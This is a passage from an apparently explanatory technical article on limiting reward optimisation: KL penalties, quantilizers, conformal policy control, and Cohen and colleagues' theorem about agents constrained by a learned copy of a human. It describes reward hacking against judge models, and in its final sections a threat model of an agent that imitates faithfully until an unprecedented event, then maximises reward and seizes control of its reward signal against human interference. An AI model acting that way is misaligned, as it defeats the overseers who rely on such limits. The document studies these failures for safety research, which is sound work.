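With light tails, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in proxy reward, and a tiny divergence allows only a tiny gain. The factor exp(U/w) splits into exp(V/w) · exp(X/w), so if error and true value are also independent, the optimal policy favours high true value just as it would without any error. If V follows a normal distribution with variance 1, for instance, its average rises by 1/w. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, and if true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without bound as w approaches zero.

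Independence between the error and the true value V is a strong assumption. In one counterexample, V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is zero unless V is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of V. But very high scores come mostly from large errors, which occur only when V is between −1 and 1, so selecting ever higher scores can't push the average true value past 1.

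The theorem also does not show that training would find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary penalty, and that true value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. An agent with a budget can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the error is. Once the reward is large, it gains most by lowering the quality of its normal responses.

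In 2024 they also tested two small reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses by the chat model Llama. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found only ones too unlikely to be worth using. Using the best of them 1% of the time would move an agent over 13 nats from the chat model and raise the expected reward by less than 0.03. At the same distance, the agent could instead restrict itself to the chat model's best response in about 600,000.

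These results fit the light-tailed case, but Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and value are not independent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why fine-tuning from human feedback works.

### Chi-squared and other divergences

Heavy tails defeat the KL penalty because its cost rises only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies. The chi-squared divergence rises with the ratio itself:

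χ²(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a|s)² / τ(a|s) − 1

Under a chi-squared penalty, an action's probability grows linearly with its reward rather than exponentially. In the four-action table with w = 1, C's probability is 0.5% instead of 83%, and D's is still zero.

The χ² divergence also blocks the heavy-tail construction if the error has a finite variance under the trusted policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in expected error is then at most the square root of the product of χ² and the variance. In the example with p(t) = 1/t³, the variance is finite, and the χ² divergence rises from about 100,000 at t = 1,000 to about 100 million at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence falls. The same inequality limits expected harm if the variance of harm under the trusted policy is finite and not too large.

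Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work in imitation learning that links chi-squared divergence to a squared penalty on learned rewards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives a training rule for language models that covers a family of divergences. The choice of divergence may make little difference to ordinary performance. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found no significant practical difference between divergences while KL stayed low. That makes sense when the agent's probabilities are all close to the trusted policy's, since the common divergences then nearly agree. But a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that all the probabilities are close, as the heavy-tail example shows. The choice matters most for rare actions, which a test of average performance can easily miss.

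### How the penalty works in practice

Direct tests of whether the penalty stops reward hacking have been discouraging. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to score well with a 14-billion-parameter judge model, and used a much larger model as the gold standard. Policies trained without a penalty exploited the judge's errors badly. Policies trained with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking when evaluated by the gold-standard model.

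The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has weight w, the agent can make an action up to exp(1/w) times as likely as the trusted policy does. That is about 22,000 times at w = 0.1, and a 435-digit number at w = 0.001. These figures are only upper limits, because training usually stops well short of the optimum, but they show how little such weights rule out. Making the penalty much heavier would eventually return the agent to the original model's behaviour and performance.

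The penalty also adds up over tokens, and most tokens have little to do with what the agent decides. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a model's written reasoning into wording and decisions, such as whether to continue or revise an earlier step. With 100 to 500 tokens of wording per decision, nearly all the penalty falls on the wording. If a model writes 500 tokens that are each 1% more likely than under the reference policy, they add about 5 nats to the penalty, as much as always making a decision that the reference policy would make 0.7% of the time.

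A related problem arises when a model's reward depends only on whether its answer matches the majority answer across its own attempts. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that the easiest way to raise this reward is to change the short final answer without changing the reasoning.

Many programs even penalise the wrong direction. For each token the agent writes, they compute

r − ln r − 1

where r is the reference policy's probability divided by the agent's. The average of this quantity is exactly KL(π‖τ), as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves. But training follows the gradient, and if the program differentiates the formula while treating the sampled tokens as fixed, the result is on average the gradient of KL(τ‖π), the direction under which the agent took D 95% of the time. Take a token with a probability of 0.5 under the agent and one in a million under the reference policy. The correct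 gradient pushes back with a strength of ln(500,000), about 13, and the faulty one with a strength of about 1.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared the two kinds of gradient by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with w = 0.1. Every version with a correct gradient outperformed the faulty one. The comparison measured only performance on test problems, so how much the error matters for rare, harmful actions is an open question.

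### Reasoning models without the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularisation. This soon stopped being true of published training recipes for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Most of these recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The original version of GRPO includes a KL penalty, but many developers removed it in 2025.

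Papers that drop the penalty give different reasons. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, so the penalty is unnecessary. It also replaces the reward model, which the policy tends to exploit during training, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Magistral* (2025) observes that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a second copy of the model isn't worth the extra computation. For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the trained model and the reference model didn't fit in the memory of two processors.

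The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) described an experiment with a penalty weight of 0.001. In the second stage of training, the penalty reduced the model's divergence from the reference model to nearly zero, and the model's score on a mathematics competition stopped improving much. *MiMo* (2025) dropped the penalty so that it would not limit the model's improvement, and reported no loss of stability. By the end of the year, *Olmo 3* (2025) described dropping the penalty as common practice and reported that doing so caused neither over-optimisation nor unstable training.

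Most of the recipes compared in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had dropped the penalty, but substantial improvements were also reported for two that kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL.

Researchers have been more likely to keep the penalty where no answer key is available. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) calls it critical for a model that trains without outside feedback. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a penalty weight of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse of a small model trained on its own confidence. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, uses a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation.

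This pattern is reasonable if the only worry is a faulty reward model, since a rule that checks the final answer is much harder to exploit. But the rule checks nothing else, so without the penalty no term in the objective favours the original model's behaviour in the rest of the response. The developers who dropped the penalty judged the results mainly by test scores and training stability, which are poor evidence about rare actions.

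Some training methods keep a KL term but use it to measure distance from something other than a trusted policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without its KL term when rewards were sparse, but that term measured distance from a recent snapshot of the agent. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with GRPO, then merging more than ten of them into one model by minimising that model's KL divergence from each specialist. Reinforcement learning had already changed the specialists, so staying close to them doesn't keep the final model close to the original.

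Huang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for moving the reference. In late 2026 they still see "little consensus" on such choices. If the reference is fixed, the penalty has to be weak for the agent to get near the maximum reward. Training can then push the probability of the best responses almost to zero before it recovers, and the recovery may take exponentially many steps. They recommend that developers use a strong penalty and regularly reset its reference to the agent's latest policy.

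That solves the problem with learning speed, but it undoes the limit. If each round reaches its optimum, t rounds with weight w give the same policy as a single round with weight w/t. In the four-action table, an agent with w = 5 takes C 0.6% of the time after the first round and 83% of the time after the fifth, and D is the only action it still never takes.

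## Capping how much more often an action may be taken

A KL penalty can let an agent take a rare action hundreds of times more often than the trusted policy does. A ratio cap prevents this by limiting how many times more often the agent may take any action. Unlike a threshold, it still lets the agent take rare actions.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed an agent of this kind, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. It ranks the trusted policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system tasked with curing cancer. A maximiser might lower the cancer rate by spreading some other fatal illness. If the trusted policy would almost never do that, a quantilizer will seldom do it either, however high the proxy reward.

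The announcement presents quantilizing as a precise form of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option instead of the best one. An ordinary satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is one good way to reach its target. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this as long as the trusted policy is also unlikely to.

### The quantilizer and its bound on harm

To construct a quantilizer, sort the actions by proxy reward, highest first. Go down the list, adding up the trusted policy's probabilities, until the total reaches q. Call the action at that point t. The quantilizer's probabilities are then

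Q(a) = τ(a) / q for every action above t

Q(t) = whatever is left, so that the probabilities add up to 1

Q(a) = 0 for every action below t

With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the trusted policy. As q approaches zero, it ends up always taking the best action in the trusted policy's support.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy:

Q(a) ≤ τ(a) / q for every action a

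This is obvious for every action except t. Let S be the trusted policy's total probability for the actions above t. Since the running total reaches q at t, S + τ(t) is at least q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives τ(t)/q ≥ 1 − S/q = Q(t).

The bound on harm follows in one line. If h(a) is the harm from action a, and h(a) is never negative, then

Σₐ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ Σₐ [τ(a)/q] · h(a) = (1/q) · Σₐ τ(a) · h(a)

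The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. Designers have to believe that the trusted policy does little harm on average, but they don't have to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

In the four-action table, B and C together make up exactly 10% of what the trusted policy does, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only those two:

| q | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected harm |
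|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trusted policy) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 3.7 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

The expected harm is always 1/q, the most that the bound allows, because all the harm comes from C, which has the highest proxy reward of the actions in the support. If the harm came from A instead, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause no harm.

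### Why a KL budget is looser

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes B and C exactly ten times as likely as the trusted policy does, so its KL divergence from the trusted policy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. It might seem that a KL budget of 2.3 nats would be about as strict as a cap of 10. But with that budget, an agent could take C up to 43% of the time, for an expected harm of about 430 instead of 10. (The agent with the highest proxy reward within the budget takes C 41% of the time.)

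The gap grows as actions get rarer. If the trusted policy takes some action once in a million times, an agent with a budget of 2.3 nats can take it about 20% of the time, which is 200,000 times as often. A cap of 10 allows the action at most once in 100,000 times.

A cap also blocks the heavy-tailed construction of Kwa and colleagues. Under a cap of 10, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion error to at most one in 100 million. Expected harm is at most ten times the trusted policy's, however heavy the tail, provided the trusted policy's expected harm is finite.

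### Why the quantilizer is the best capped policy

Taylor proved that the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward of any policy that obeys a cap of 1/q. The quantilizer is therefore the best policy by proxy reward when designers know only that the harm is never negative and require the agent's expected harm to be at most 1/q times the trusted policy's, whatever the harm turns out to be.

1. Take any policy that makes some action a more than 1/q times as likely. If a happens to be the only harmful action, the policy's expected harm is more than 1/q times the trusted policy's. To meet the requirement for every possible harm, a policy therefore has to obey the cap for every action.
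2. Under the cap, no action can have a probability above τ(a)/q. To maximise the proxy reward, give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the quantilizer.

Skipping the very top of the ranking, where the proxy reward is most likely to be wrong, helps only if designers have some reason to think that the harm is there, which is more than the theorem assumes they know. In the four-action table, an agent that skips the top 0.1% and samples from the next 9.9% takes B every time and does no harm. But it makes B about ten times as likely as the trusted policy does, so its worst case is no better than the quantilizer's, and its proxy reward is lower.

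### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

The theorem also assumes that the things designers left out of the reward can only make matters worse. Carey examined what happens without that premise. As before, U is the proxy reward, I is everything left out of it, and designers know that the trusted policy's average unmodelled loss is at most k. The best guarantee then depends on what else they know about I:

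| What designers know about I | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average of U + I |
|---|---|---|
| It is never above 0 | A quantilizer | Quantilizer's average U − k/q |
| It is never above some b > 0 | A quantilizer | Quantilizer's average U − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| It is never below −M | The optimiser or the trusted policy | Highest U − M, or trusted policy's average U − k |
| Nothing more | The trusted policy | Trusted policy's average U − k |

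The first row is Taylor's case. A smaller q raises both the proxy reward and the possible loss, k/q. If the rewards and harms in the four-action table are in the same units, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee for any k between about 0.007 and 0.2. For a larger k, copying the trusted policy is better. The trusted policy's harm in the table is 1, so the quantilizer gains 1.9 in proxy reward and loses 9 to extra harm. A quantilizer is worth using only when fairly common actions have much higher rewards than average, or when the trusted policy does very little harm.

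In the second row, hidden benefits can offset hidden losses in the trusted policy's average. Suppose that q = 0.1 and that b and k are both 1. The quantilizer drops the actions that make up 90% of the trusted policy's behaviour. Each of these might bring a hidden benefit of 1, and each of the remaining actions a hidden loss of 19. The trusted policy's average is then 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, which is what the designers were told to expect. The quantilizer takes only the actions with hidden losses, so it loses 19.

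The third row covers cases where the possible damage has a known limit but the hidden benefits may not. If no action in the four-action table could do more than 50 units of unmodelled damage, an optimiser that took D would be guaranteed a total of at least 50. If M were much larger, copying the trusted policy would be safer. No mixture of the two policies can guarantee a higher total than the better of them.

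If I is unbounded in both directions, any departure from the trusted policy can be arbitrarily bad. A departing agent must take some action more often and another less often. Carey proves this by assigning a hidden loss to the first action and a hidden benefit to the second, in amounts that cancel out under the trusted policy but not under the agent's. Scaling both up then makes the agent's loss arbitrarily large.

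This last case is plausible. A power-grid operator's routine choices may sometimes prevent a blackout and sometimes cause one. An agent that ranks those choices by cost could keep the ones that cause blackouts and drop the ones that prevent them. In its announcement, MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. It also lists repeated decisions, because caps on successive choices can multiply.

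### Three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, giving each a proxy reward that differed from the true one.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the pure optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (driving out of a valley) | 901 | How far right the car is | −1 for every time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time in motion plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
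| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time spent between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car demonstrations by playing the game, made the Hopper ones with a student volunteer, and took the pinball ones from an existing dataset. (The separate counts for the two Hopper players, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735 rather than 3,835.)

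To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the best fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey used q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. At q = 0.01, only about 38 demonstrations remained in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the pure optimisers in all three tasks, but they compared much less favourably with a network that imitated all the demonstrations. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 beat imitation by a wide margin, but those with larger q did not improve on it substantially. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is more favourable than the results.

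Quantilizers had their clearest success in Hopper, even though the theory guarantees nothing there. Video Pinball is the only task with a guarantee, since the hidden part of its reward is a penalty and can never be positive. Among Hopper's human players, leaning forward was correlated with better runs, so the demonstrations with the most lean also scored well on the true reward. The optimiser leaned much further than any player had, and fell. The proxy reward was a good guide only within the range of human play, which is the situation quantilizers are meant for.

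The networks only approximated quantilizers, because each learned from a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour and imitated it imperfectly. The 1/q cap applies to an exact quantilizer, so the experiments show how the approach performs but don't test the cap.

### When high reward comes only with harm

A quantilizer helps only if some of the trusted policy's high-scoring actions are harmless. Suppose a newspaper editor writes misleading headlines 10% of the time, and these get the most clicks. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks headlines by clicks will write a misleading one every time. Its harm is still bounded at ten times the editor's, but only a better proxy reward would fix the problem. Changing q would not, because a larger q mixes in some honest headlines that get fewer clicks, and a smaller q selects the misleading headlines that get the most.

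Designers can check for this if they can judge the true value of a sample of actions. *Best-of-n* sampling, a common method with language models, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the method's performance depends on a single curve, which gives the average true value of responses at each quantile of the proxy score. Going from n samples to n + 1 changes the result mainly through the part of the curve near quantile 1 − 1/n. If the curve falls at the highest quantiles, drawing more samples eventually makes the results worse. A quantilizer's average true value is the average height of the same curve over the top fraction q.

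Best-of-n also satisfies a ratio cap. The agent can return a response only if it is among the n samples, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also gives a bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence, or 1.4 nats for n = 10. In the four-action table, the best of ten samples is A 35% of the time, B 64% and C 1%. The expected harm is about 10, the same as for the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the proxy reward is 2.4 instead of 3.1. The optimality theorem implies this ordering, since both policies satisfy a cap of 10. With n = 1,000, best-of-n takes C 63% of the time.

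Anyone who can sample from the trusted policy can approximate a quantilizer, for example by drawing 1,000 actions and choosing at random from the 100 with the highest proxy reward. The trusted policy can be a generative model (one that produces outputs like those it learned from), such as a language model trained on human writing. The wiki page *Quantilization*, last edited in 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

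*Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives two reasons to doubt that this approach is worthwhile. First, finding an output in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples, so the computation required grows much faster than the benefit. A thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection, and using a larger model or training it for longer may achieve the same improvement with less computation. Second, lowering q increases danger along with capability. If a plan to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry is as rare under the model as a plan to do something terrible, sampling with any q small enough to find the first may also find the second.

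A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that optimise directly, in tasks that don't require much selection, and were never meant to be safer than the generative model itself. The commenter adds that designers might avoid repeated sampling by training another model on the selected outputs. The commenter is more worried that the original model may not be safe. No cap can help with that, since every bound is a multiple of the trusted policy's own harm.

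### Setting the cap from the trusted policy's record

Someone still has to choose q, and a value like 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate. Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, lets designers name the failure rate they will accept, α, and then computes a cap from the trusted policy's record. It needs a trusted policy τ and an optimised policy π, which developers may have trained in any way they like. For a number β, the capped policy is

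π_β(a|s) = min( π(a|s), β · τ(a|s) ) / ψ(β)

where ψ(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is very small, the second term in the minimum is always the smaller one, and the result is the trusted policy. When β is very large, the result is the optimised policy.

Suppose that in the four-action table, the optimised policy takes A 1% of the time, B 9% and C 90%:

| β | A | B | C | How many times likelier C is than under τ |
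|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 1 | 9.9% | 89.1% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 81.8% | 9.1% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 900 |

The ratio is capped at β/ψ(β), not at β itself, as the last column shows. Cutting back an action's probability leaves the total below 100%, and dividing by ψ(β) scales every probability up again.

To choose β, the program has to estimate how often a capped policy would fail without running it, which it does by reweighting the trusted policy's record. If the capped policy would take an action ten times as often as the trusted policy did, each instance of that action in the record counts ten times. This requires only the two policies' probabilities and a label giving each recorded action's loss, from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst.

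1. Start with the smallest β, which gives the trusted policy.
2. Compute the weight π_β(a|s)/τ(a|s) of every action in the record.
3. Add one imaginary action to the record, with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, to stand for the unknown next action.
4. Take the weighted average of the losses. If it is no more than α, raise β a little and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use the last β that passed.

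Suppose designers will accept C 2% of the time, and the record contains 1,000 actions, of which 900 are A, 99 are B and one is C. At β = 1, the recorded C and the imaginary action each have a weight of 9.9. The weights sum to about 1,010, so the estimated failure rate is 19.8/1,010, or 1.96%. A slightly larger β would bring it above 2%, so the search stops just past β = 1, and the agent takes C about 1% of the time. If the designers knew the trusted policy exactly, they could let the agent take C 2% of the time, but the limit is lower because they have only 1,000 recorded actions.

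Searching upward from the trusted policy and stopping at the first failure is safer than estimating the risk of every capped policy and choosing the most aggressive one that looks safe. Some of the estimates are too low by chance, and choosing among all of them tends to select those. The risk also needn't rise steadily with β, so a high-risk policy may look safe after several milder ones have failed, and the upward search stops before reaching it.

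To draw from the capped policy, the agent can use rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimised policy and keeps it with probability

min( 1, β · τ(a|s) / π(a|s) )

If the agent rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 1 in the example, it keeps every A and B it draws but only about one C in 900, and it needs about ten draws for each action it keeps. For small β, it is more efficient to draw from the trusted policy and keep the action with probability min(1, π/(βτ)). Either way, the agent doesn't have to compute ψ(β), which would require summing probabilities over every possible text or molecule. Designers can also change α without retraining either policy.

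### What the guarantee requires

For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

Here ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record is swapped for another. If α is 0.2 and a swap changes β by 5% on average, the expected loss is at most 0.24. The result holds for a finite number of records, not just in the limit, and it assumes nothing about how the world produces losses. It does require that

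- the trusted policy's true failure rate is at most α;
- all the policies have the same support;
- new situations come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

The theorem also applies to exact weights, which require too much computation once the data come from different policies over several rounds. In practice, the program treats all past data as if they came from a single mixture of those policies and estimates the largest weight from a sample.

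The guarantee holds only on average over situations and possible records. In the example, a record of 1,000 actions has about a 37% chance of containing no C, and the search then lets the agent take C about 2% of the time instead of 1%. A system that meets its target across all patients may also fail far more often with one group. Stronger guarantees exist, but they need more assumptions or more caution.

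The imaginary action in step 3 makes the method ill suited to very rare harms. Even if all n recorded actions were harmless, the estimated failure rate would be roughly the largest weight divided by n, so the true cap can't go much above αn. With 1,000 records and a tolerance of 2%, the limit is about 20. With a tolerance of one in a million, the agent would need about a million harmless records before it could depart from the trusted policy at all.

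Conformal policy control also limits only the harm that people have measured and labelled. A quantilizer's bound covers even harms that nobody has thought of, as long as the trusted policy seldom causes them. A capped policy has the same kind of bound, with β/ψ(β) in place of 1/q, but the search sets β without considering unmeasured harm. In later rounds, the program may also measure ratios from the previous capped policy instead of the original policy. Three rounds with a true cap of 10 could then make an action 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. The search would still check the measured failure rate in every round, but the bound on unmeasured harm would loosen each time.

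### Medical answers, data selection and sequence design

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first tests the search procedure on a simple filter rather than a capped policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from four medical collections totaling 4,851 questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The filter removes every claim whose confidence score falls below a threshold, to limit the share of remaining claims that are false.

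A stricter threshold can increase the share of false claims. If the most confident of three claims is false and the other two are true, raising the threshold until only the most confident claim remains increases that share from one third to 100%. Earlier conformal methods assume that the loss moves in one direction as the threshold rises, so they don't directly apply. The new search kept the share of false claims, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as the two comparison methods, and often many more.

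The second experiment did use a capped policy. A program chose which data points to learn from in three datasets, which covered the movements of a robot arm (8,192 records), the noise of aircraft wings (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). Such programs tend to choose points where their predictions are uncertain, and the researchers made those points likely to break an artificial constraint. With α = 0.2, the capped policy kept violations at the target rate while its prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without the cap.

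In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Some sequences are infeasible, just as some proteins cannot be produced, and testing one wastes an evaluation. Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80% over several rounds of training. The cap kept it near the level the researchers chose. With α above 0.6, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations.

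A supplementary test on a two-dimensional search problem, with α = 0.4, gave similar results. A standard method designed to learn the constraint exceeded the target violation rate at all three settings the researchers tried. Adding the cap brought violations well below the target, with similar or better rewards.

These results suggest that limiting exploration does not always reduce performance. An optimised policy often takes forbidden actions that are also useless, and a cap keeps it from wasting effort on them. But the best results in sequence design came with a tolerated failure rate above 60%, which is reasonable when a failure wastes one computer evaluation but would be unacceptable if it meant losing a patient. None of the experiments involved a harm that was both rare and severe.

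## When the trusted policy is known only through a learned copy

Every limit described so far compares the agent's probabilities with the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy is a person, nobody can look up those probabilities, so designers have to train a model on a record of the person's actions and compare the agent with this learned copy. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit that would work with the person's actual probabilities can fail with the copy's, even when the copy is about as good as the record allows.

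### Close to the copy, far from the person

Training the learned copy, ξ, reduces its average loss on the recorded actions, which amounts to reducing KL(τ‖ξ). The limit on the agent keeps KL(π‖ξ) small. Even together, these don't guarantee the small KL(π‖τ) that designers want. According to the paper's Proposition 1, KL(τ‖ξ) and KL(π‖ξ) can both be arbitrarily close to zero while KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

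The proof uses a choice between two outcomes, one of which the person never picks. Suppose the copy gives that outcome a probability of 0.5%, and the agent does the same:

KL(τ‖ξ) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005

KL(π‖ξ) = 0

KL(π‖τ) = ∞

The copy is nearly perfect by the measure used in training. The agent matches the copy exactly, but once in 200 decisions it does something the person would never do.

This agent only repeats the copy's error, but an optimiser can amplify it. In the four-action table, the trusted policy never takes D, which has a proxy reward of 100 and does a million units of harm. Suppose the copy is right about the other actions, apart from a negligible rescaling, but gives D a probability of one in a million. Expected harm then changes as follows:

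| Rule | Harm if the limit uses the trusted policy | Harm if it uses the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without optimising | 1 | 2 |
| Support constraint | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| KL penalty, w = 5 | 6 | 997,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 20 |

The quantilizer performs best because its bound is a multiple of the copy's expected harm, which is only 2. The KL penalty fails because D's reward multiplies D's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, before rescaling.

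Sampling from the copy is nearly as safe as relying on the person. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. The danger here comes from optimising a reward with the copy as the constraint.

In a situation that keeps recurring, more data reduces the error, but slowly. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian rule, assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an outcome that has never occurred in n trials. After 1,000 trials, an agent that makes the outcome certain incurs a KL divergence of ln 1,002, or 6.9 nats. After a million trials, the figure is 13.8 nats. In a new situation, even this slowly growing protection may be missing, which is the subject of the paper's main theorem.

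### A copy made from every program

The theorem concerns an idealised copy based on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every program that computes probabilities for the next symbol in a sequence, and works like this:

1. Give each program a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start ahead.
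2. After each new symbol, multiply every program's weight by the probability it gave that symbol, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. To predict the next symbol, take the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

No computer can run this in full, since there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. Theorists use it as a model of a learner that rules nothing out too early.

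The method copies a person by predicting the next action from a history of alternating actions and observations, in which the person chose the first k actions.

The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical string of a hundred random digits has high complexity. The theorem also uses the term "event" for any condition on the history. An event is unprecedented until the first time it happens. In one of the paper's examples, the event is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House.

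### Theorem 1: a cheap switch to maximising reward

By Theorem 1, once a simple event E happens for the first time, some policy earns almost the highest achievable reward while its KL divergence from the copy stays small. The divergence is measured over the rest of the agent's run, and the bound on it holds whatever the agent observes.

To prove it, Cohen and colleagues build the policy into the copy:

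1. Take any program that models the person. Write a second program that runs the first one until E happens. After E, it searches for a policy worth more than some target v and follows that policy.
2. The second program is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d. This covers code for the reward U, code for recognising E, and the number that tells the search when to stop. That number is v times the probability of the history h so far. The constant d covers the remaining code, such as the search itself.
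3. The second program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the first one's.
4. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data from before E can change the ratio of their weights.
5. Every program has a modified partner of this kind. When E happens, the partners together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
6. From then on, the copy gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. No ratio inside the KL formula exceeds 2^Δ, so the total divergence is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

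(The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the printed bound is still true but looser.)

If Δ were 30, the modified programs would hold about a billionth of the weight, and the agent could switch to maximising reward with a KL divergence of about 21 nats. Those programs would barely affect an ordinary prediction, but an optimiser can find and exploit them.

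The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs after E, how many of the person's actions the copy has seen, or how careful the person was. Even a thousand years of records from people who never cut a safety cable would leave the ratio unchanged, because both programs predict those records equally well.

The agent also doesn't need to start in a new situation. It can behave exactly like the copy, using none of its KL budget, until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then use the whole budget. This works as long as the reward doesn't depend on acting early.

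Cohen and colleagues then consider an agent that earns the sum of its future rewards. A program for adding up rewards is very short, so K(U) is small. If the agent could guarantee the maximum reward only by taking control of its own reward signal and keeping people from interfering, and if it were able to recognize this, the budget would have to be fairly tight to stop it. The theorem shows that the copy's good training record is no protection if both conditions hold, but it doesn't establish that either does.

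How tight the budget must be depends on d, which the paper calls small. In an ordinary programming language, a search procedure with Bayes' rule and a few conditions might take 400 characters, or 3,200 bits. That is about 2,200 nats, over a hundred times the largest budget in the paper's experiment. But the limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, and an agent that writes ten million tokens and diverges from the copy by only 0.001 nats per token uses 10,000 nats. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to a penalty that looks tiny per token but accumulates without limit, though not to a lifetime budget of 20 nats.

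### Why more data helps so slowly

As the record grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented. E then takes more bits to describe, and designers can safely allow a larger budget. But by Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log t and log log log t.

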